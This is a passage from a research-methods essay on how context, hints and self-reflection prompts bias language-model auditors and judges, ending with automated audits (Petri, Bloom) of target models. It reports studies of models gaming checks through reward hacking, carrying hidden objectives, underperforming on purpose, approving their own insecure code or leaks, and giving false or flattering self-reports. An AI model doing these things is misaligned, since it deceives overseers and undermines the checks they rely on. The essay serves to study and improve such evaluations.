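Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false note from that of pointing at a suspicious operation. False assurances cut the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat caught from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised the share of patched functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It seems more likely to look for a check when told that the check is missing than when told that it exists.

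Accuracy can hide this effect in auditors that flag nearly everything, because a false alarm can't make them flag much more. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, again relative to true notes. Across seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The researchers had settled on this test before running these models, and false assurances had the stronger pull towards their own claim in six of the seven.

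When deepseek-chat had to verify each note in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually spot the falsehoods when it looked. Part of the asymmetry may still arise because false assurances are harder to refute. Showing that a check is absent means reading everything that might contain it. The model refuted every false assurance in 36 of 57 pairs of functions and every false alarm in 48.

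Liu and Gao then looked for a way of presenting the notes that would make auditors check them. Rewording assurances as claims to verify worked best of the first four methods they tried, raising detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, the gain shrank to 7 points, from 38% to 45%, and was not statistically significant. They had chosen the best method using the same functions on which they measured its gain, so luck had probably inflated the first result.

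They then compared strategies on a separate development set and tested the winner once, on 300 unseen pairs. In the winning strategy, a separate call checked each note against the code, and the auditor then saw which notes the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain with qwen-plus was 6 points, which was not significant. Instructions can work in other settings. Yang, Song and colleagues found that prompts telling agents to verify reduced their reliance on corrupted tool results. But anyone who relies on such an instruction should test it on cases not used to choose it.

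### Names, reputations and earlier verdicts

Some hints contain no specific claim that an auditor could check. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their 435 harmless counterparts, and varied only the surrounding text. They tested the halo effect by attributing the code to a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, and anchoring by saying that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. They tested framing, which belongs with the general instructions rather than with hints about the case, by varying the task, for example by stressing either the delays that false alarms cause or the harm of missing a flaw. The gap in hit rate between the reassuring and alarming versions averaged 33% of the models' neutral hit rate for framing, 24% for anchoring and 18% for the halo effect.

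Across 48 combinations of model and wording, the false-alarm rate rose 0.99 points for each one-point rise in the hit rate. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that such hints make a model more or less willing to flag code without making it better at detection. This fits a shift in the criterion, but the models could barely tell vulnerable code from harmless code even with a neutral prompt, so the hints could not have reduced their skill by much.

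They also consider whether a model might be using the hint sensibly, since a junior author could be a reason to look more closely. They reject this, arguing that closer inspection of harmless code would not produce more false alarms. But an auditor with almost no sensitivity *should* rely heavily on any hint it has reason to trust, and its false alarms will then rise. The result does show that a score obtained with such hints may reflect the hints more than the auditor's skill.

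Averages can also hide opposite changes. The author's reputation changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's hit rate by less than a point, but 12 verdicts on vulnerable functions flipped one way and 15 the other. Some of these flips may be random variation between runs. GPT-5.2 flagged more code when the author was the security expert. It identified the real flaw in two of the nine vulnerable functions that it flagged only in that condition, so a scoring rule that ignores the reason for a flag would overstate the gain.

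Most of these models raised more false alarms when told that a tool had marked the code VULNERABLE, whereas false alarms in the notes given to Liu and Gao's auditors improved their accuracy or left it unchanged. One possible explanation is that Liu and Gao's auditors could check the notes' claims about particular operations, but a bare verdict contains nothing specific to check. The answer format may also matter, since Shahriar and colleagues demanded an immediate verdict with an explanation of at most ten words, while Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning. Nobody has varied the content of the notes and the answer format separately.

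Naming a source can change judgments of ordinary prose too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on contested topics and rate their agreement with each one under ten conditions, nine of which named a source. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. When the source was "a person from China", Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China", because it reasoned that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

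Such statements have no answer key, so the study shows that the source affected the ratings but not which rating was better. The University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, recommends running evaluations both with and without the source. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in peer review in *Prestige over merit*. They randomised the authors' identities on identical manuscripts, and revealing any identity cut a model's recommendations to reject by about a quarter.

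### Other reviewers' opinions

An auditor may also see what other reviewers thought. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), models answered questions, read the opinions of six invented people and answered again. The six opinions were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Six judge models then rated each final answer twice, once without seeing the opinions and once with them.

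On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the opinions were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. Averaging over the judges would hide most of these shifts.

The analysis doesn't show that Mistral is a conformist and the others are contrarians, because it records whether the opinions were right, not whether the rated answer agreed with them. A judge that sees six correct opinions effectively has the correct answer, so it should give a wrong answer a lower rating. To separate good use of the opinions from bias, an experimenter has to pair both right and wrong opinions with both right and wrong answers.

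The opinions also influenced the answers. On TruthfulQA, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that the final answer endorsed the false claim rose from 14% without opinions to 33% when all six opinions were wrong. Measuring the effect on the auditor therefore requires holding the audited material fixed, as Guerra and colleagues did.

### When blinding removes needed evidence

Hiding all context from the auditor would prevent these effects, but it would often make the audit impossible. Without the contract, an auditor can't tell whether an invoice charges the agreed price. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges assess 1,100 claims with and without the source documents. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of unsound claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, was 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to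 80% with them. Even the most expensive judge could not make up for the missing documents.

Adding correct context does not always help. On news summaries, a judge wrongly flagged 80% of correct sentences without the source article and 31% with it. Adding a good human-written summary alongside the article raised the rate to 70%, probably because the judge objected to true sentences that this summary omitted. But on questions with a single right answer, adding that answer improved accuracy.

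The auditor should therefore see whatever determines whether the case is faulty, such as a contract, a specification or a source. Names and reputations don't determine this, so an experimenter can usually remove them. Reports and tool warnings are harder to handle because they mix observations with conclusions. Arslan suggests storing the two in separate fields, so that the auditor can receive only the observations. Shahriar and colleagues note that a programmer's description of a change may be the only statement of what the code is for. They suggest hiding it when the auditor judges security and showing it when the auditor checks whether the code does what it should.

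Another option, proposed by Guerra and colleagues, is to have the auditor judge the case first without the context and then with it, and to report both verdicts. Liu and Gao tried a version of this with their notes. It made true notes slightly more useful but gave little protection against false assurances.

### Crossing the hint with the case

To control for case-specific priming, the experimenter gives the auditor three versions of every case, one with no hint, one with a right hint and one with a wrong hint. For the firm, the cases would be faulty invoices and corrected copies of them. A warning is the right hint for a faulty invoice and the wrong hint for a corrected one, and an all-clear is the reverse. The experimenter should report the share of invoices flagged for each of the six combinations of invoice type and hint.

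Each version should go to a fresh session, since an auditor that sees many notes in a row could learn how reliable they are. Right and wrong notes should be equally specific and concern the same item on the invoice, because a warning that always points to the altered line reveals where to look. The experimenter should also use equal numbers of right and wrong notes instead of copying their real frequencies. If 90% of the notes on 200 invoices were right, only 20 would be wrong, too few to measure either kind of error well. The experimenter can reweight the cells afterwards to match the error rate the firm expects.

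*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a note's presence from the effect of its content. One group of judges learns only that a submission is a revision, while another also sees a randomly drawn earlier score. For the firm, the first group's equivalent would be a note stating only that the software had processed the invoice. A supplier's reputation is neither right nor wrong about a particular invoice, so the experimenter can attach each reputation equally often to faulty and clean invoices.

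Shahriar and colleagues' results for Llama 3.3, rearranged by whether the attached verdict was right, show how to read such a grid.

| Attached verdict | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 49% |
| Right | 69% | 23% |
| Wrong | 28% | 68% |

If 80% of the verdicts were right, these rates would raise accuracy from 51% to 65% and d′ from 0.07 to 0.75. Almost all of the improvement would come from the verdicts, since Llama would be no better at reading code. Among functions marked VULNERABLE, it flagged 69% of the vulnerable ones and 68% of the harmless ones. Among those marked SAFE, it flagged 28% of the vulnerable ones and 23% of the harmless ones.

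An experiment that tests a guide should fill in this grid with and without the guide. A guide that only makes the auditor trust the notes more will raise scores where the notes are right and lower them where the notes are wrong. If the guide improves the auditor's checking, the auditor will get better at telling faulty invoices from clean ones that carry the same note.

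## Asking the auditor to reflect on its own work

The invoice firm's guide ends with an instruction for the auditor to describe what it overlooked on its first pass. Prompt writers add instructions like this one, or "list the biases in your review", to make an auditor more careful. But such requests can also lead the auditor to invent flaws in its own work, and a study that counts these as self-knowledge will credit the prompt with an improvement that did not happen.

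### How a request produces a fault

An auditor told to "list the biases in your review" seems to have ignored the instruction if it replies "none". A quota adds to the pressure to report something. According to *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a model that has to name three specific flaws in its own answer may pick three points of style, and counting verdicts will not reveal this.

To fill the list, the model can draw on its review and on what people have written about common reviewer mistakes, but neither shows what caused its verdicts. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), random sampling determined a model's choice in a game, and the researchers put that choice into the conversation history. The model's later preference matched the choice in about 99% of cases, and its explanations fitted it too. A model can therefore give a convincing reason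 that played no part in the original choice.

Finally, a scorer has to decide how much to trust the auditor's account of its own work. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks a model "What might you miss or get wrong?" and what exact sequence of events would push it past its limits. A judge model's ratings include whether the model genuinely introspected and whether its self-report predicted a failure that actually occurred. A fluent invention could pass the first test. The second is much better because it can be checked against the transcript.

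To illustrate what a request to describe omissions could do, suppose the firm runs 100 sessions in each arm, and its logs show that the auditor skipped at least one invoice in 30 of them.

| | Plain request | Request to describe omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Admits skipping, when it did skip | 3 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Admits skipping, when it did not | 1 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Share of admissions that are true | 75% | 31% |
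| d′ for its own omissions | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The auditor makes 91 admissions with the request and 4 without it, but the 91 are hardly more accurate than a blanket confession, which would be right 30% of the time. A scorer without the logs would see only the counts and wrongly conclude that the request made the auditor far more self-aware. The request can also inflate the main score. If each arm reports 300 faults in the invoices and the scorer adds the self-findings to the total, the arm with the request leads by 391 to 304, even though it audited the invoices no better.

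### Confessions with nothing behind them

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, questioned Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits that researchers had trained into other models but not into Llama: inventing citations, steering users away from anything that might harm animals, praising Anthropic researchers' work uncritically, and promoting themselves over rival models. Llama confessed to each habit on 17.5% to 20% of the 40 relevant questions. Two Qwen models confessed on 0% to 2.5%.

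These confessions count as false because nobody trained Llama to have the habits. But Llama may still sometimes invent citations, and only a record of its behaviour could show whether it does. Some other answers must be false because they contradict each other. Llama 3.1 8B affirmed that it deliberately underperforms only on one coding benchmark, only on hacking challenges, only on a set of maths problems, and on all tasks. Llama 3.3 70B affirmed that it had a hidden objective and denied that it had a secret one.

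A version of Llama 3.3 70B with a real hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, made both kinds of error. It denied this objective in eight answers and admitted to it in three, and it also falsely claimed a secret objective to take over the world. Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of gpt-oss made no false confessions on the 11 questions about underperforming. Models differ in how readily they confess, so an experimenter has to measure this for each auditor.

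### Self-reports that follow the wording

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published study, set out to show that self-reports depend on when the experimenter asks for them. Two Claude models estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal, after reading a sentence with a planted figure that was about three times too high or too low. Either before or after giving each estimate, they also had to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" it. The preregistered prediction was that the models would name the planted figure more often when they made the list before estimating, but they named it in nearly every reply in both cases.

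The planted figure had moved the typical estimate by 15% or more in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question, so the models seemed to be reporting an influence that was usually absent. But AI reviewers of a draft pointed out that a misleading figure always *could* bias an estimate, so naming it was correct whether or not it had done so. A second experiment showed that the wording of the question mattered much more than its timing. When asked only for elements that "actually changed" the estimate, the models named the figure in 9% of replies given before the estimate and 5% of those given after it.

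Under the second wording, the reports were somewhat informative. The models named the planted figure in 42% of the 24 replies whose estimate had moved towards it and in 4.5% of the other 336, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. However, the scoring rule was also stricter. When the old rule was applied to a sample of the new replies, the figure counted as named in 42% to 79% of them, and no more often in those whose estimate had moved towards it. "What biases could have affected your review?" has the same defect as the first wording, because it also asks about reviews in general. Under the first wording, the models listed even the meaningless prefix "Survey item 47 of 50" in 24% to 32% of replies.

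Self-ratings can be just as sensitive. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. They also had a tool that was described as a remedy for "processing strain" but did nothing for the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used the tool, compared with 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model, after a neutral status check.

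The soothing description alone was enough to lower the ratings, which fell by 1.29 points even when the tool returned a neutral message. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and report only on the task, the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool. The models chose when to use the tools, so part of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually high rating. The neutral tool only partly controls for this, because some models rarely used it.

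Szeider allows that the description may have changed something inside the model, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Even so, the rating did not reflect the task, which was as hopeless as before. An auditor that rates its own thoroughness could likewise rate itself higher after using a "double-check" tool that checks nothing.

### Self-criticism and good judgment

A more self-critical auditor may not be a better one. In Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models read three short exam answers about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the right matches and asked each model to explain its choices.

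| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, but it criticised itself the most. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. A score based on the quality of self-criticism would have ranked it first.

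DeepSeek may still have described its errors correctly, since a model that stereotypes often should mention stereotyping often. But GPT-4o did almost as badly and hardly ever used the word, so how often a model uses it reveals little about how the model judges. The study used only three texts, and Lee counted the word without checking whether each explanation was about the model itself.

Accurate self-criticism should at least help a model avoid repeating a mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models write trick questions, told them which ones had failed, and had them try again, with or without first explaining the failure. When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way 85% of the time. The rate was 84% for models that worked from their own explanation and 89% for models that only retried, so the explanations made little difference.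 This was an easier test than an open request to find one's own faults, because the failures were real and the models were told which items had failed.

### When a false self-finding changes the audit

False self-findings add to the count, and if the auditor is allowed to revise its verdicts after reflecting, they can also make the audit worse.

In 2023, methods such as Self-Refine seemed to show that models improve when they criticise their own answers. Other researchers soon found that some of the gains depended on outside feedback, including access to the right answer, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The paper's own results are mixed. On logic puzzles where a model can easily check whether a solution works, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On the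 multiple-choice half of a hard reasoning benchmark, it led Claude Haiku 4.5 to change 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by just half a point, but because only 35% of the model's original answers were right, it lost more than a third of its correct answers.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that did not exist. Self-correction did the most harm on easy questions, where the models had more right answers to begin with. Telling an auditor to find its own mistakes is therefore riskiest when the auditor is usually right.

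Telling a model it was wrong may do more harm than criticizing its reasoning. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned correct answers when the prompt stated that they had "previously evaluated incorrectly", but never did so when they received a critique of their reasoning without that cue. Asking "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon four of its 20 correct answers. These tests were small, with only 20 correct answers per model.

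A model's false finding about its own work lasts longer if the model stores it. Reflexion is a method in which an agent writes a note on why it failed and reads the note before its next attempt. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old logs of GPT-3.5 agents using Reflexion to do simulated household chores. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, the agent kept writing nearly the same note, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the right object. One agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, and all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

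Dixit and colleagues then erased the notes before each attempt. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, where it had needed seven and eight attempts with the notes. It still failed the other 14, so the false notes were not the main obstacle. Giving the agent the failed actions from the log raised the share of notes that named the right object from 0% to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task, which may account for part of the gain. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time without this help, but solved only two of the 16 tasks.

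If an auditor keeps notes on its own weaknesses and wrongly concludes after the first file that it is too lenient with large suppliers, it will read every later file with that in mind. The sessions in the reflection arm are then no longer comparable with those in the other arms, even if the auditor was asked to reflect only once.

### Leniency towards its own work

Models also make the opposite error. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. The ratings' AUROC, the chance that a random piece of working code gets a higher rating than a random piece of broken code, was 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. It fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's own previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. The ratings rose mainly for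 broken code.

Models were also more lenient when rating the safety of their own work. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was in their own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Stating who wrote the code typically changed ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The leniency also often disappeared when the code in the model's turn came from another model. Testing self-review on ready-made examples would therefore miss most of the problem.

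Where a claim appears also affects whether a model corrects it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Qwen-72B flagged a wrong claim 70% of the time after the researchers moved it from the model's own reasoning into a block labelled as memory. When they left the claim in place and told the model to distrust itself, it flagged the claim at most 23% of the time, and two of the three distrust prompts lowered the rate below baseline. A model asked for general self-criticism can thus report faults that don't exist and still miss a real one.

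Models are also often lenient when they describe their behaviour in general. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between how models said they would act and how they acted was 0.04, and they understated their harmful behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.16 when the question was about AI assistants in general, and to 0.22 when the model only had to say in which of two situations the behaviour was more likely. The better predictions therefore seem to reflect knowledge of AI assistants rather than of the model itself.

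Training can lead the same model to admit most of its failures or few of them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, which rewarded only correct answers. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Two auditors with similar skill can therefore differ greatly in how many faults they admit.

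### Confession training and its two error rates

If admitting faults depends on training, developers can try to train for it. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes doing this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model writes a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed and judges whether it followed each one. A second model rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer.

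In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a percentage of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

The figure also leaves out false confessions, so a model that confessed after every answer would score a perfect 0%. OpenAI charts false confessions but gives no rate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a newer version, compares reports from before and after training. When the bad behaviour had not occurred, the model mostly denied it or left it out, and training made little difference. When it had occurred, training made a clear admission much more likely. That is the right pattern,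 but the follow-up gives no false-positive rate either.

When violations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most confessions false. If a model breaks an instruction in 20 of 1,000 answers, confesses to 19 of them and confesses falsely after 5% of the other 980, only 19 of its 68 confessions (28%) are true.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward, because a second model can easily verify a specific admission. The argument holds for a rule such as a required word count, where a false confession is just as easy to refute. It is weaker for the part of the report that lists uncertainties and difficult judgment calls, since almost any answer could have involved some. They also wonder whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's, but have not yet tested this. The results so far concern replies to a fixed request.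 Confessions that a second model draws out through repeated questioning bring further problems.

### Controls for self-findings

To measure false self-findings, the experimenter needs work without the fault in question. For the invoice firm, the simplest fault to use is one that a log can verify, such as leaving invoices unopened. In half of the sessions, the experimenter sets a step limit that stops the auditor before the last few invoices. In the other half, the auditor has enough steps to open them all, and the experimenter replaces any session in which it doesn't. Both groups then get the same reflection request. The hit rate is the share of cut-short sessions in which the auditor reports unopened invoices, and the false-alarm rate is the share of complete sessions in which it does. The experimenter computes d′ and c from these rates with the usual formulas.

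The experimenter should check each self-finding against the log where possible. If the auditor reports that it skipped the currency conversions, the log must show that it did. No log records why the auditor reached a verdict, so claims about influence need a different test. If the auditor writes that the supplier's good reputation swayed it, the experimenter can rerun the case several times without the reputation and see whether the verdict changes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach, since models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided without a cue, while rerunning them without it gave the answer directly. Self-findings that neither method can settle, such as "I may have been too cautious", should be counted separately and earn no credit.

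To test whether an auditor's self-report is about the auditor at all, the experimenter gives it its own review in one new conversation and another model's review of the same invoices in another, and asks for a list of biases each time. If the two lists are much the same, the auditor is reciting common failings of reviewers. A third session should leave the auditor's own review in its own earlier turn, because that is where Khullar and colleagues found leniency. The experimenter can also compare each self-report with the logs of other sessions, which requires no new sessions. If the report fits those logs as well as its own, it contains nothing specific to the session it describes.

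The request should offer "nothing to report" as a full answer and make it exactly as easy to give as a confession. Jin and Chen's prompt was unbalanced because it added further steps only after a "no". A balanced request would be "State whether you opened every invoice, and cite the entry in the log that shows it." Offering this answer does not guarantee that auditors will use it honestly, since Xue's auditors flagged many clean logs even though the prompt allowed for zero defects. Researchers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on the clean sessions, whatever the wording of the request.

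A comparison arm should also receive a neutral request of equal length, such as one to describe the order in which the auditor read the invoices. Any request for an account makes the model write more, which could change its verdicts. *The Self-Report Inversion* hints at this effect. In that study, the planted figure moved the typical estimate in 8 of 60 combinations when the models gave only a number, but in 5 and 4 when they also had to list influences. The difference is too small to prove much, but it is a reason not to use a bare prompt as the baseline. The experimenter should save and score the findings about the invoices before sending either request, and score them again afterwards if the auditor may revise them. The first score measures the original audit, and comparing it with the second shows how the audit changed after reflection.

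A study that uses self-ratings such as "how thorough was your review?" should include Szeider's test, in which some auditors get a tool that returns "quality check complete" and does nothing else. If their self-rated thoroughness rises while the logs show the same work, the ratings cannot be used as an outcome measure.

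## Audits that question another model

Researchers also use language models to audit other models, usually by having one converse with the other. Petri, an open-source tool for this, uses three models. The auditor invents a situation and writes everything the target model sees, including the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the user's messages and any tool results. The target responds, and a judge scores the transcript, usually from 1 to 10, for behaviours such as deceiving the user. A high score counts as a finding about the target. Bloom, a related tool, generates many conversations about one behaviour to estimate how often it occurs.

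An auditor that questions another model helps to create the evidence, because the target reacts to what the auditor writes. Priming can enter at three stages. First, the auditor's instructions usually name the behaviour to look for. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) told its auditors that they were "trying to elicit a specific behaviour from the target model". Second, the auditor's messages can suggest an answer to the target. Third, the judge knows which behaviour to look for and reads the auditor's suggestions along with the target's replies. If the auditor's question assumes that the target was biased and the target agrees out of politeness, the judge can cite that agreement as evidence of bias.

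Instructions can also let the auditor keep trying until the target misbehaves. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, told the auditor to try other phrasings if the target behaved well and to end the audit once it misbehaved. They scored only the final version of each conversation. If a target misbehaves on 10% of attempts and the auditor makes up to five independent ones, about 41% of audits will end in misbehaviour. This method can show whether a model can misbehave, but it overstates how often it does.

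### A confession counted as conduct

One experimenter encountered these problems while using Petri to test Claude models for reciprocity, a bias towards people who have helped the model. The target model had to split $100,000 between two AI researchers with equally good ideas, and could look up a profile of each. One researcher had helped the target and the other had hindered it. The target then chose which of them would get a further $20,000. The kind of help differed across six versions: polite messages, research money, work on the model's capabilities, support for its release, software permissions, or opposition to its replacement.

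Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above 7 out of 10 for reciprocity nearly every time. But in the transcript that the experimenter examined, the auditor, playing a Dr. Vasquez, kept objecting to the target's recommendation and argued that loyalty matters in the real world. The target moved to a 60/40 split in favour of the researcher who had improved its capabilities, then to 80/20, then to 95/5, which looked more like giving in to the user than repaying a favour.

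Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored high much less often, and when it did, the judge mostly cited statements that the target had made after its decision. In a conversation that scored 10 out of 10, the auditor asked what it would suggest about AI systems in such roles if one could develop preferences based on how people had treated it. The target replied that it had "rewarded allies and punished skeptics". In a similar case from Bloom, a simulated user said that ChatGPT had answered a question incredibly well, dared the target to match it, and later asked whether the comparison had made it try harder. The target said "probably a bit", and the conversation scored 7 for reciprocity. The experimenter called this sycophantic guilt, meaning that a model admits to wrongdoing because the user implies it. Over 20 trials, Bloom elicited sycophantic guilt more easily than reciprocity.

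To find out whether the confessions were true, the experimenter built a controlled version of the scenario about polite and rude researchers. In one arm, the profiles included five friendly messages from a researcher named Chen and six rude ones from another named Rodriguez. The other arm used the same profiles without the messages. Across 100 runs, Chen received $55,891 on average without the messages and $54,788 with them, so being polite did not increase the amount he received.

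The experimenter then ran the scenario again and, after the decision, sent a message labelled as a system audit, asking whether anything other than merit had influenced the decision, how the model had weighed the interaction history, and whether it would have decided the same way if the histories had been reversed. Another model rated the replies for sycophantic guilt, giving an average of 6.37 out of 10. The rating did not depend on how much money Chen had received. In one run the model gave Rodriguez $55,000 and still confessed that factors other than merit had influenced it. In another it gave Rodriguez $60,000 and wrote that it may have "bent over backward" to avoid favouring Chen.

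This is good evidence that the confessions did not track conduct, but it has two weaknesses. First, the messages might have made the model favour Chen in some runs and overcompensate in others, leaving the average unchanged, so the second explanation might be true. Comparing the spread of the allocations in the two arms would help to settle this. Second, the rating of 6.37 has no baseline, because no run ended with a neutral request. In many of the admissions, the model said only that the messages "may have" had an influence, which is a fair answer from a model that cannot observe its own reasons. *The Self-Report Inversion* had the same problem when it asked what "could" bias an estimate.

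The experimenter concluded that Petri and Bloom are better for starting an investigation than for finishing one, and that controlled tests should follow. That seems right, since the two averages were enough to answer the question about reciprocity without a judge.

### What the auditor knows in advance

Slater and colleagues tested how much an audit's result depends on the material given to the auditor. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in simulated programming jobs. One behaviour they looked for was reward hacking, in which a model makes a project's checks report success without doing the work. Every arm used the same basic instructions. In one arm the auditor also received a real codebase to draw on, and in another it received transcripts of the target taking a published test for reward hacking, along with the abstract of the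 paper that introduced the test. Three judge models scored each conversation, and the table shows the average reward-hacking scores from about 20 conversations per cell.

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok auditing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
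| Grok auditing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 scored between 1.3 and 9.1 with the same auditor and the same basic instructions. A reader who saw only one of these scores would draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

Slater and colleagues found that scores rose almost as much when they gave the auditor the abstract alone as when it had the transcripts, which show how the target tends to misbehave. The abstract describes how to provoke reward hacking by writing tests that contradict the specification, so that a model can pass them only by cheating. The auditor probably learned this method. The five scenarios that Kissane and colleagues wrote already include an impossible test, and when Slater and colleagues ran those, the transcripts and abstract no longer raised the scores.

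This kind of priming differs from the reciprocity case because the judges were scoring what the target did. The extra reward hacking was presumably real, but it occurred in a harsher situation, so the scores can't be compared across audits unless the auditors had the same information.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either resource on the two other behaviours they studied, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. In the harmful-compliance audits, a safeguard blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a possible cybersecurity risk, but only when the model had no codebase, so the researchers excluded its audits from that comparison. If they had instead averaged the conversations that were not blocked, the codebase arm would have included an auditor that the other arms lacked.

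### Realistic settings

A target may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kissane and colleagues measured how recognisable Petri's conversations are by showing a judge an audit transcript beside a real one and asking which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit, and it would be 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. Across 50 reward-hacking audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

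The share of audits in which the target hacked did not change significantly. It rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but with large error bars. This is reassuring for reward-hacking audits of these models, but the change in realism was limited, since the judge still picked the real transcript about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

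Slater and colleagues, by contrast, found that a codebase sharply reduced reward hacking when Grok was the auditor. They suggest that the codebase may limit the auditor's freedom to invent a tempting situation, or that targets cheat less in realistic situations. Their judges rated the conversations as more realistic only in the two pairings where scores fell, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

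The judges' scoring rules may also explain part of the disagreement. Kissane and colleagues told their judge to ignore any hack that the user had permitted or encouraged, even by saying that the tests must pass. When Slater and colleagues applied this stricter yes/no rule to their own audits of the same scenarios, the drop was no longer significant. They attribute this to the coarser scale. The rule may also have excluded hacks that an auditor with more freedom had talked the target into.

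Real materials do not make up for an implausible plot. In a scenario about a model facing shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% after real materials were added. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

### Who seems to be asking

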